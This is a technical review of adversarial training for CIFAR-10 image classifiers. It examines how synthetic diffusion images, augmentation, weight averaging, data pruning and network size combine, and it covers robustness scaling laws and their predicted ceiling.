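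Labelling errors did limited harm here too. When the team replaced its 95.68%-accurate labelling classifier with one that was only 74.47% accurate, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 fell from 60.73% to 58.15%, but more than half of the gain remained.

The million DDPM images raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 6.29 points and a WRN-70-16's by 6.44, from 57.14% to 63.58%, so the gains from network size and synthetic images were almost exactly additive. A more artificial experiment shows when they might not be. The team treated BigGAN's images as real data and trained networks on 99% Gaussian samples and 1% BigGAN images. On new BigGAN images, a WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than a ResNet-18. This gap was much smaller when most of the training images came from BigGAN, so extra capacity seems to matter most when realistic images are scarce.

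### A better generator, more images and longer training

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model, and measured a drop in FID from 3.28 to 1.82. They also used EDM to generate images for specified classes, so each image came with a label and needed no pseudo-label.

The closest comparison with the older generator is a 2022 recipe by Pang and colleagues, which used the same networks, number of images, batch size and number of epochs. EDM's images raised robust accuracy from 61.51% to 63.35% on a WRN-28-10 and from 63.74% to 65.54% on a WRN-70-16. Other settings may have differed, but the gain of 1.8 points on each network is further evidence that the gains from better images and larger networks add together.

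Wang and colleagues changed the number of denoising steps to vary image quality with everything else fixed. They also tried a version of EDM that doesn't take a class as input. All the models in the table are WRN-28-10s trained for 400 epochs with a million synthetic images.

| Denoising steps | FID, class given | Robust accuracy | FID, no class given | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
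| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Within each version, a lower FID goes with higher robust accuracy. Five runs of the 63.35% recipe varied by only ±0.12 points, so even some of the smaller differences are probably real. But FID can't explain everything, because images generated in ten steps with the class given had a worse FID than images generated in twenty steps without it (2.48 vs. 1.96), yet led to higher robust accuracy (62.81% vs. 62.45%). More reliable labels are one possible reason. If the 2022 recipe is a fair baseline, roughly half of EDM's 1.8-point gain came from giving the class and half from the lower FID.

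The team then varied the number of synthetic images. The table gives robust accuracy at the checkpoint that did best on validation images and at the end of training.

| Synthetic images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
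| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first 500,000 synthetic images add 8.4 points, and the next 49.5 million add 1.8. Robust overfitting also disappears within the first 500,000. Early stopping adds nine points without synthetic images but nothing with 500,000 or more, so the gains from early stopping and synthetic images overlap almost completely.

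Wang and colleagues attributed the levelling off to the network's limited capacity. The length of training offers a simpler explanation for part of it. Each epoch in these experiments contains 50,000 images, 35,000 of them synthetic, however many are available. Over 400 epochs, the network trains on at most 14 million different synthetic images, so it never uses most of a set of 50 million.

With 20 million synthetic images and larger batches, longer training raised robust accuracy from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 65.66% after 800 and 67.31% after 2,400. Without synthetic images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it from 54.57% to 53.13%, even with early stopping. The effect of doubling training time was therefore 3.4 points higher with the synthetic images than without them, an interaction that is among the largest departures from additivity in these experiments.

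The record of 67.31% for a WRN-28-10 came from three steps beyond the 2022 recipe. The new generator added 1.8 points, increasing the set from 1 million to 20 million images added 0.9, and longer training with larger batches and slightly more synthetic images per batch added 3.0. The larger set may account for part of the last gain, since it makes long training worthwhile.

A better image generator may also help more when training is longer. It added 1.8 points after 400 epochs, and 4.6 points after 2,000 epochs in the leaderboard's less controlled comparison of two WRN-70-16s.

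Extra data also changes the best settings for other parts of training. Pang and colleagues found in 2020 that large batches reduced robustness when training on CIFAR-10 alone. With 5 million synthetic images, Wang and colleagues found that larger batches helped, raising robust accuracy from 63.90% with 128 images per batch to 65.50% with 2,048. The weight of the TRADES penalty, β, mattered little, with results between 63.03% and 63.35% for every value from 3 to 8.

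### Altering the images already available

Data augmentation adds almost no computation. Nearly every CIFAR-10 training recipe pads each image by four pixels, crops it back to its original size at a random position and sometimes flips it left to right. Rice and colleagues found that stronger methods such as cutout and mixup barely improved on early stopping.

Gowal and colleagues suggested that altered images stay too close to the originals to teach the network anything new. To check this, they found the nearest neighbour of each mixup image among the training images, the test images and the other mixup images. For an ideal source of new images, the nearest neighbours would be split equally among the three groups. For mixup, 90.3% of the nearest neighbours were training images and 3.9% were test images. For DDPM images, the shares were 29.3% and 29.2%.

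Wang and colleagues tried five stronger methods on top of a million synthetic images, and none of them beat padding, cropping and flipping:

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding, cropping and flipping | 63.35% |
| Cutout | 63.30% |
| IDBH | 63.24% |
| RandAugment | 63.12% |
| AutoAugment | 62.86% |
| CutMix | 62.81% |

CutMix pastes part of one image into another. AutoAugment and RandAugment combine changes such as rotation and colour shifts. IDBH was designed for adversarial training and had been the best of these methods without extra data. Its failure here suggests that synthetic images already supply the variety that augmentation is meant to add. Augmentation can help more when no extra images are available, particularly when combined with weight averaging.

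### Discarding images to save time

Large synthetic datasets take time to generate and space to store, and a network must train for a long time to benefit from them. Several teams have therefore tried to identify which images the network doesn't need.

To build their set of one million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% in each class. They also trained a network on five million images without this selection, and it reached 64.05% robust accuracy, compared with 63.35% for the selected million. Both networks trained for 400 epochs of equal size, so discarding four fifths of the images saved storage but no training time, and it probably reduced robustness slightly.

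Discarding images saves training time only if the network then trains on fewer images in total. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested this by removing images from CIFAR-10 itself. Dropping a random 40% of the training images lowered accuracy under the strongest attacks by 8 points. Dropping 80% lowered it by 14 points and made training three times as fast. This is a poor tradeoff, since most improvements to a training recipe add only one or two points.

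Choosing the images carefully seems to work better. *Less is More* (2023) reports training up to 3.44 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 2.02 times faster on CIFAR-100, with robust accuracy similar to or better than training on the full sets. Adding other ways of speeding up adversarial training brought the speedup on CIFAR-10 to as much as 5.66 times with TRADES and 5.12 times with MART.

*Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* chooses images by their margin, which is their distance from the boundary where the network's answer changes. It drops images far from the boundary, on the grounds that an attacker can't easily push them across it and they teach the network little. It reports a saving of up to 76% over earlier fast methods.

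This criterion is nearly the reverse of the one used for web photographs, where researchers keep the images that a classifier is most sure about because the others may show something outside the ten classes. CIFAR-10 images that the classifier is unsure about do belong to those classes but are difficult examples. Synthetic images that it is unsure about could be of either kind.

Recent studies have applied data selection to large sets of added images. In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) scored the importance of each image in a small set and extrapolated the scores to a larger one, which avoids scoring every image directly. They report that this shrank the dataset while maintaining robustness. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh,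 Xu and Zhang (2025) selected unlabelled or synthetic images by clustering them according to a network's internal representations. If such methods also work with the strongest training recipes, a small part of a huge synthetic set may provide much of its benefit.

### Why synthetic images help

Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit of synthetic images mainly to their quality, with a lower FID meaning that the training data is closer to real images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) doubt that quality is the most important factor. Hu and colleagues (2024) observed that images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real ones, and Huang, Chen and Lin suggest that this may be related to the benefit.

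Huang and colleagues' own evidence comes from the list of numbers that a network feeds into its last layer. They found the directions in which these lists vary most and counted how many the network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. A WRN-28-10 needed 14 when trained without synthetic images and 11 when trained with them. Easier training images might explain this simpler representation, but the difference is small, and the number of directions that gave the highest robust accuracy rose from 9 to 11. Huang and colleagues present the idea as a suggestion for future work.

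The experiments with different generators support part of each view. Reducing the number of denoising steps from ten to five raised the FID from about 2.5 to 35 and lowered accuracy by five points, so very poor images clearly help less. The StyleGAN2 results and the comparison of images generated with and without a given class both show that FID is a less reliable guide to how much good images help. Conditioning the generator on a class may also make its images more typical of that class and so easier to classify, which would fit Huang and colleagues' suggestion.

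Wang and colleagues also concluded that EDM's images include some that are hard to classify robustly, and that training on these helps. This is consistent with the claim that synthetic images are easy, because an image can be easy to classify when clean but hard to classify under attack. To separate the effects of ease and quality, researchers could divide one generator's images into sets with equal FID but different classifier confidence, and train a network on each.

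A generator can also help without producing any images. Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the classifier for representing an attacked image in a similar way to a frozen diffusion model:

$$L = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(h_{x'}),\,h^{\text{diff}}_{x}\big)$$

Here L_AT is the adversarial training loss, h_x′ is the classifier's representation of the attacked image, and h^diff_x is the diffusion model's representation of a slightly noisy copy of the original image. The small trainable network g converts one representation into the other, sim is cosine similarity, and λ weights the similarity term.

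| Network | Synthetic images | Without the extra term | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 57.71% | +2.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% | +0.74 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% | +0.55 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% | +0.72 |

The gain is much smaller when the network also trains on synthetic images. This is consistent with both methods transferring some of the same information from the generator, although the networks compared are different.

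That knowledge seems to come from learning to generate images, not merely from seeing noisy ones. Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design, trained to classify noisy images. With a million synthetic images, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without the extra term.

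## Experiments that combine the changes: do the gains add up?

When researchers combine small changes to the loss, the activation function and the averaging of parameters, the total gain matches the sum of the separate gains to within the noise. Some other combinations are far from additive. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, seems to lower robust accuracy slightly on its own but raises it by three points when combined with parameter averaging. Most of that gain disappears when the training set includes synthetic images.

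### A recipe built from single-change tests

After testing changes one at a time, Gowal and colleagues combined the most successful ones: the TRADES loss, weight averaging, the SiLU activation function and a WRN-70-16 network. When they trained with extra photographs, those photographs made up 70% of each batch. The combination reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data, compared with the previous record of 53.74%, and 65.88% with extra data, compared with 59.53%.

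On networks the same size as the previous record holders, the recipe gained 3.12 points without extra data and 3.27 points with it. The larger network therefore added only 0.34 points without extra data, but 3.08 points with it. Much of this difference may arise because the earlier record without extra data already used a network with 186 million parameters, while the one with extra data used 36 million.

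The team also used the recipe to train two networks for which it had plain baselines, so the combined gain can be compared with the sum of the separate gains. All the single-change gains in the table come from WRN-28-10.

| Change | With extra images | CIFAR-10 alone |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | +1.04 | +1.11 |
| Weight averaging | +0.73 | +1.41 |
| SiLU | +1.13 | +0.80 |
| 30% original and 70% added images per batch | +0.95 | |
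| Sum of the separate gains | +3.85 | +3.32 |
| Gain of the combined recipe | +4.35 | +3.91 |

With extra images, the combined recipe raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 58.41% to 62.76%. Without extra images, it raised that of a WRN-34-20 from 52.91% to 56.82%. These improvements exceeded the sum of the individual gains by 0.50 and 0.59 points, which might suggest that the changes reinforce one another.

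Chance could easily produce a surplus of that size. The first surplus depends on the combined model, four models with one change each, and a baseline averaged over ten runs. With R_S for the combined model and R₁ to R₄ for the others, it equals

$$R_S - (R_1+R_2+R_3+R_4) + 3R_0$$

If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the whole expression has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The second surplus is about as uncertain.

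The combined models also include changes that the sums leave out. The one with extra images apparently used the team's own selection of 500,000 photographs, which had gained 0.71 points over the baseline's selection when tested alone. It also lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which had lowered the score of a plain WRN-28-10 by 0.54 points. Adding both effects to the sum raises the predicted gain from 3.85 to 4.02 points, and adding only the effect of the photographs raises it to 4.56. The actual gain was 4.35 points, between these two predictions.

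The model trained without extra images used batches of 512 instead of 128, which adds 0.88 points by itself. Including this raises the prediction to 4.20, above the actual 3.91. In the paper's detailed results, the gains from SiLU (0.60) and from averaging at a decay rate of 0.995 (1.30) are smaller, which would lower the prediction to 3.89. The larger batches could therefore account for the entire surplus.

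Gowal and colleagues' results are thus consistent with additive gains, but they test only whether the total gain is additive. The four changes form six pairs, and a positive interaction in one pair could cancel a negative one in another.

The choice of photographs is the only change that the team tested both alone and within the full recipe. In the full recipe on WRN-70-16, going back to the older selection lowered robust accuracy by 0.81 points, from 65.87% to 65.06%. This is close to the 0.71 points that the newer selection gained on the plain WRN-28-10, even though the two setups differ in loss function, activation function and network size.

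### Training settings that depend on the amount of data

Gowal and colleagues used different learning-rate schedules for training with and without extra images. Their tests of one change at a time show why the same training settings would not have suited both cases.

| Setting changed | Effect on CIFAR-10 alone | Effect with extra images | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ instead of none | +5.06 | +4.83 | −0.23 |
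| Ten attack steps in training instead of four | +2.89 | +2.92 | +0.03 |
| 400 epochs instead of 200 | −0.64 | +1.04 | +1.68 |
| Batches of 1,024 instead of 128 | −0.20 | +1.70 | +1.90 |
| Cosine learning-rate curve instead of two drops | −3.31 | −0.54 | +2.77 |

Weight decay and a stronger training attack each have almost the same effect in both columns, so their effects add to that of extra images. The last three settings, which control the optimisation, all do better with extra images than without. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the baseline with extra images already uses larger batches and twice as many epochs. But the interactions are several times larger than the noise, and Wang and colleagues later found the same pattern for longer training with synthetic images.

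Because of these interactions, the measured gain from the extra photographs depends on the other training settings. Adding them gains 5.91 points with batches of 128 and 7.81 with batches of 1,024. A team will underestimate the photographs' value if it adds them without adjusting its other settings, and overestimate it if it tunes those settings too but attributes the whole gain to the photographs.

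### CutMix and weight averaging

Rice and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues had both concluded that augmentation beyond simple cropping and flipping did little for robustness. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, showed that this changes when the trainer averages the parameters. They trained WRN-28-10s on CIFAR-10 alone with TRADES and SiLU:

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging |
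|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | +7.47 |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% | +0.78 |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% | about +5.0 |

The 52.5% comes from a related experiment, in which two CutMix networks scored 56.35% together, 3.82 points more than one of them alone.

Starting from padding and cropping without averaging, switching to CutMix alone loses about 1.1 points and adding averaging alone gains 0.8. Making both changes gains 3.8 points, whereas adding the separate effects would predict a loss of about 0.4, so the interaction is about 4.2 points. A combined recipe built only from changes that had helped on their own would have left out CutMix.

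Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by treating weight averaging as a way of combining several models that takes little extra compute. Averaging the predictions of different models helps most when they are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Averaging the parameters has much the same effect as averaging the predictions if the network is roughly linear near those parameters. With cropping, robust overfitting makes later versions of the network worse, so the average includes increasingly poor models, whereas robust accuracy stays level late in training with CutMix.

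The team checked this by comparing three versions of one network, saved 2,000 steps apart. Their robust accuracies were 53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%, but of the 10,000 test images, each version got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right. As expected, CutMix networks kept improving as the average lengthened, up to the highest decay rate tried, 0.999, while networks trained with cropping did best at 0.9925 and then got worse.

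The results from combining separately trained networks are weaker evidence for the explanation. Two networks trained with cropping scored 55.69% together, 1.25 points above the single network the team compares them with, which scored 54.44%. The gain with CutMix was much larger, at 3.82 points. But the single network trained with cropping used weight averaging, and the one in the CutMix comparison seems not to have. Measured from the 53.66% scored without averaging, the gain with cropping would be 2.03 points, so the difference between the cropping and CutMix gains may be smaller than it looks.

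Overfitting also can't explain the first row of the table, where averaging most helps the network trained without augmentation, even though that network should overfit fastest. Perhaps averaging also smooths out random fluctuations between updates, which may be larger when every epoch repeats the same images. The gains from averaging and cropping overlap strongly. Starting from no augmentation and no averaging, cropping alone gains 11.4 points and averaging alone gains 7.5, but together they gain only 12.2. Augmentation and averaging therefore don't always reinforce each other.

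With averaging, CutMix gained 1.8 points over cropping on a ResNet-18, 2.3 on a ResNet-34 and 2.9 to 3.6 on four Wide ResNets. Moving from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 added 2.7 points with cropping and 2.6 with CutMix. The gains from CutMix and network size therefore add up among the larger networks, while very small networks benefit less from CutMix.

### CutMix and synthetic images

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier preprint by the same team (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues), reports all four scores needed to test CutMix combined with synthetic images (neither, each alone and both). It uses WRN-70-16 networks with weight averaging and images generated by the diffusion model DDPM.

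| | Padding and cropping | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images | 57.14% | 60.07% |
| Synthetic images | 63.58% | 64.20% |

CutMix alone adds 2.93 points and the images alone add 6.44, which sum to 9.37. Together they add 7.06, so the interaction is −2.31 points, about five times the 0.46-point standard deviation expected from four single runs.

Adding CutMix first improves accuracy by 2.93 points, and then adding the images improves it by another 4.13. In the reverse order, the images add 6.44 points and CutMix only 0.62. Averaging the two orders gives 5.3 points for the images and 1.8 for CutMix, but this is only a convention for dividing the credit. The 64.20% model is also the leaderboard entry that scored 7.1 points above the best earlier WRN-70-16 without added images. The synthetic images account for most of that gain in either order.

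Better images may remove the benefit of CutMix. With a million images from a newer diffusion model, Wang and colleagues found that CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by half a point. Their network also used weight averaging, so whether averaging and CutMix reinforce each other seems to depend on how much data the network has.

### Representation alignment and synthetic images

The gains from diffusion model alignment, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2026, probably overlap with those from synthetic images in a similar way. Alignment trains the classifier to represent attacked images much as a frozen diffusion model represents the originals. It adds about 4% to training time on CIFAR-10, and the diffusion model is not needed after training.

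The gains from alignment and from the decoupled KL loss both shrink when training includes synthetic images, perhaps because robust accuracy is harder to raise when it is already high. To allow for this, the last column of the table divides each gain by the baseline's error, which is 100% minus its robust accuracy. Without synthetic images, for example, the baseline's robust accuracy is 55.27%, so a gain of 2.44 points removes 2.44/44.73 of the error, or 5.5%.

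| Added method | Network | Synthetic images | Gain | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | WRN-34-10 | none | +2.44 | 5.5% |
| Alignment | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | +0.74 | 2.0% |
| Alignment | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | +0.55 | 1.7% |
| Decoupled KL loss | WRN-34-10 | none | +1.88 | 4.2% |
| Decoupled KL loss | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | +0.44 | 1.3% |
| Alignment | ViT-B/2 | 20 million | +1.27 | 3.8% |
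| Alignment | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | +0.72 | 2.5% |

After adjusting for the higher baseline, each method's benefit still shrinks by about two thirds as the number of synthetic images rises from zero to 20 million, so the baseline explains only a small part of the decline. Most of the overlap between CutMix and synthetic images also remains after this adjustment. If each removed the same share of the remaining error with or without the other, the combination would reach 66.1%, 1.9 points above the actual score.

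The largest drop, from 2.44 to 0.74 points, coincides with a change of network from WRN-34-10 to WRN-28-10. The two networks are similar in size, and Gowal and colleagues' plain baselines for them differed by only 0.4 points, so the change is unlikely to explain the whole drop. But the training recipes also differ, and a clean test would train one network in all four conditions.

Comparisons on a single network are less conclusive. On WRN-28-10, the gain from alignment falls from 0.74 to 0.55 points when the number of images rises from 1 million to 20 million. Huang and colleagues averaged three runs with alignment but took the baselines from other papers or released models. Those baselines vary by about a tenth of a point, so the 0.19-point difference could be chance. The alignment method is also slightly different with more than 1 million images, because it compares representations at two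 noise levels instead of one. The decline is clearer on ViT-B/2, but training length also differed, from 500 epochs with 20 million images to 2,000 with 50 million.

Longer training may replace some of the benefit of alignment. With 1 million synthetic images, training an ordinary WRN-28-10 for 800 epochs instead of 400 raised its robust accuracy by 0.61 points, almost as much as alignment did.

Huang and colleagues call synthetic images and alignment complementary, based partly on how many directions in the classifier's representation are needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Alignment raised this number from 14 to 42 without synthetic images, but only from 11 to 15 with them. Synthetic images lowered the number both with and without alignment, so the two methods do seem to change the network differently. Even when each method contributes something the other lacks, their combined gain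 can be smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

### Taking a method apart

Component studies instead start with a complete method and test which parts produce its robustness. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton studied Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which Xu and colleagues published in 2023. DyART is designed to increase each image's margin, its distance from the nearest point where the network's answer changes.

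An older method by Elsayed and colleagues estimates the margin from the gap between the score of the correct class y and that of its strongest rival y′:

$$R(x)\approx\frac{z_y(x)-z_{y'}(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x)-\nabla_x z_{y'}(x)\|_1}$$

The denominator measures how quickly an attacker can close the gap by changing every pixel value at once. If the gap is 2 and the denominator is 100, the estimated margin is 0.02, or about 5/255, so an attack with a limit of 8/255 should succeed.

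Training penalises margins below a chosen size. DyART changes this procedure in several ways:

- It starts with a period of ordinary training, called burn-in.
- An exponential penalty gives the most weight to images closest to the boundary.
- It searches for the nearest boundary point with FAB, one of AutoAttack's attacks, instead of using the estimate above.
- It replaces the strongest rival's score with a smooth combination of all the rivals' scores, which gives a "soft" boundary.
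- It computes how the margin changes with the network's parameters more accurately.

Brooks and colleagues added these parts to the older method in stages, using a VGG-16, a fairly small convolutional network. They left out weight averaging and synthetic images, which Xu and colleagues had also used. The table shows the versions that did best against APGD-CE, the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack.

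| Version | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Older margin method | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and a heavily weighted exponential penalty | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB and the soft boundary | 25.70% | 0% |
| Full DyART | 33.52% | 33.24% |

In Brooks and colleagues' own AutoAttack results, the version with both burn-in and the exponential penalty had almost no robustness left under the full set of attacks. This contradicts their conclusion that the two parts greatly improve robustness. The gains under APGD-CE almost certainly come from gradient masking. A network can raise its estimated margin by making its scores more extreme, which also makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish.

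They also credit the more accurate margin gradient with DyART's jump to 33.24%. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. Judging by their names, the two versions with FAB left out the burn-in and the exponential penalty, so the full method differs from them in at least three ways. Adding the gradient alone to the older method would test whether it is enough by itself, and removing one part at a time from full DyART would test whether the gradient works only with the other parts.

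### Adding one change, removing one, or testing every combination

Researchers usually measure a change in one of two ways. An add-one test applies it to the baseline, which gives the single-change gain gᵢ. A remove-one test, often called an ablation, takes it out of the finished recipe S and records the loss in robust accuracy. If changes interact only in pairs, the remove-one result is

$$h_i = R_S - R_{S\setminus i} = g_i + \sum_{j\in S,\;j\ne i} I_{ij}$$

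The two tests agree when the interactions are zero or cancel out. They disagree about CutMix in both of the cases above. In the weight-averaging case, CutMix loses 1.1 points in the add-one test, where it is used alone, but gains 3.1 in the remove-one test, where weight averaging is already in use. In the synthetic-image case, it gains 2.9 points in the add-one test but only 0.6 in the remove-one test.

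Tests that remove one change at a time can make valuable changes look worthless. If two changes prevent the same problem, removing either one does little because the other still works. For example, synthetic images and early stopping both prevent robust overfitting. An ablation of Wang and colleagues' final recipe would therefore show no benefit from early stopping, although a team without synthetic images would badly need it. Tests that add one change at a time miss changes that only help in combination.

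Running both tests on k changes takes 2k + 2 models. A large difference between gᵢ and hᵢ shows that change i interacts with at least one other change, but not which one. A full factorial design can identify it, but requires training a model for every combination of changes, or 2ᵏ models. For TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU, a larger network and extra images, that means 32 models. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150, so the number isn't prohibitive, although half of the 32 would use the larger network, which takes more compute to train.

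A factorial design also measures interactions more precisely than four single runs do. With 32 models, researchers can estimate each pairwise interaction eight times, once for each combination of the other three changes. Averaging those estimates reduces the standard deviation from 0.46 to about 0.16 points, and comparing them shows whether three or more changes affect one another jointly. If researchers assume that such joint effects are negligible, they can estimate all ten pairwise interactions from a carefully chosen half of the models, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points.

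No published experiment seems to cross the loss, averaging, activation function, network size and data in this way. The closest is Gowal and colleagues' grid of network depths and widths, trained with and without extra images. The gains there were nearly additive, but the grid covers only size and data. The cases of CutMix and early stopping show that other pairs of changes can behave very differently.

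Anyone running a full factorial experiment would also have to decide whether to tune the settings separately for each combination. In Gowal and colleagues' results, the interaction between weight averaging and extra images is −2.66 points with a fixed decay rate of 0.999, but only −0.78 with the best rate for each case. Fixed settings can therefore make two changes seem to conflict when one only needs adjusting. But separate tuning requires training many more models and gives each combination more chances to score well by luck.

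## Scaling laws: how far larger models and more data can go

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data or training compute. The most detailed scaling law for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 treats the benefits of size and data as additive, with diminishing returns to each. It predicts that accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited resources, but that figure comes from a long extrapolation.

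### A formula for size, data and image quality

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, following the recipe of Wang and colleagues. They used three image generators and varied the number of denoising steps in one, which gave seven levels of image quality with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. At four levels they trained on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million synthetic images, and at the other three on up to 30 million. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once, so the effects of more images and longer training are confounded.

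They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

L is the TRADES loss on test images under attack, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The second term does the same for data. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. (The exponent β has nothing to do with the weight of the TRADES penalty.)

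Image quality enters through B′ and E′:

$$B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta},\qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\varepsilon}$$

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Worse images raise the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, because ε is positive, and they shrink the part of the loss that more images can remove, because ζ is negative. At an FID of zero, B′ equals B and E′ equals E.

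For a network with 100 million parameters trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, E′ is 0.48 × 2.65^0.16, or 0.561, and B′ is 9.89 × 2.65^−0.28, or 7.53. The size term is 6.69 divided by 100 million to the power 0.24, which is 0.080. The data term is 0.109, so the predicted loss is 0.750. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert loss into accuracy, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, which gives 69.5% here. This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

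| Parameters | Images | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Gain over first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 million | 0.750 | 69.5% | |
| 400 million | 100 million | 0.727 | 71.2% | +1.7 |
| 100 million | 400 million | 0.721 | 71.7% | +2.2 |
| 400 million | 400 million | 0.698 | 73.4% | +3.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.660 | 76.3% | +6.8 |

Quadrupling both model size and data takes 16 times the computation and gains 3.9 points. Quadrupling both again multiplies the computation by another 16 but gains only 2.8 points. Halving the scaling law's size term requires a network about 18 times larger, and halving its data term requires about 20 times as many images.

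The separate gains in the table add up exactly only by assumption, because no term in the formula contains both N and D, and accuracy is modeled as a linear function of loss. The evidence for this assumption is that the formula fits real runs well, including runs at two levels of image quality that the team kept out of the fit.

The team fitted the formula without networks that had fewer than 100 million parameters and were trained on more than 10 million good images, because these networks did worse than it predicts. Size and data interact here, since small networks can't make full use of so many images. This rule excluded 12 of the 40 runs available for fitting the first five constants. Including the excluded runs changed the constants only slightly, so the additive formula is a reasonable approximation, but it works best for large networks.

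In the formula, improving image quality helps more when there are more images. Lowering the FID from 6.79 to 1.65 gains 4.3 points with 10 million images and 5.8 points with 100 million. This agrees with the leaderboard, where a better generator seemed to help more when training was longer.

### Dividing a compute budget

Training a network of size N on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger network means fewer images. With good images, the scaling formula implies that both should increase at nearly the same rate. Given 100 times as much compute, the network should be about 9 times as large and the number of images about 11 times as large. With the worst images, another of the team's methods implies that most of the extra compute should go to the network, because additional poor images help little.

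By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for the computation used to train it. It has 267 million parameters and trained on about 100 million images, counting repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation for a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, which could therefore train on about 340 million images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The formula predicts a gain of about 0.7 points, with 0.4 from the new balance between model size and data and 0.3 from slightly better images. This is close to the actual gain of 0.9 points, considering that the fit excluded the region where this small network lies.

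The smaller network also takes less computation to run once trained. A network half the recommended size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same predicted loss.

The team's best model, the WRN-94-16 that tops the leaderboard at 73.71%, has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million samples, including repeats. Training it took about seven times as much computation as training Wang and colleagues' model. According to the formula, about 2.5 points of its three-point lead over that model come from more images and longer training, and roughly 0.3 points each come from the larger network and better images.

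### The predicted ceiling

If network size and data grow without limit, only E′ remains. With perfect images, E′ is 0.48, which converts to an accuracy of 89.8%, hence the predicted ceiling near 90%. With the best-quality images available to the team, E′ is 0.561 and the ceiling falls to 83.7%.

The conversion from loss to accuracy is one weak point. It uses a straight line that fits the team's own models closely, but those models were all far below 90% accuracy. The line gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so the true relationship cannot stay linear all the way to zero.

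The predictions also depend on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried two alternatives, one that extends the trend of the best run at each budget and one in which poor images limit the benefit of more data. For a budget of 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the first alternative predicts a loss of 0.50, the main formula 0.61 and the second alternative 0.63. The team considers these results similar, but the same straight line converts them to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. With perfect images and unlimited growth, the second alternative has an accuracy ceiling of 87% instead of 90%.

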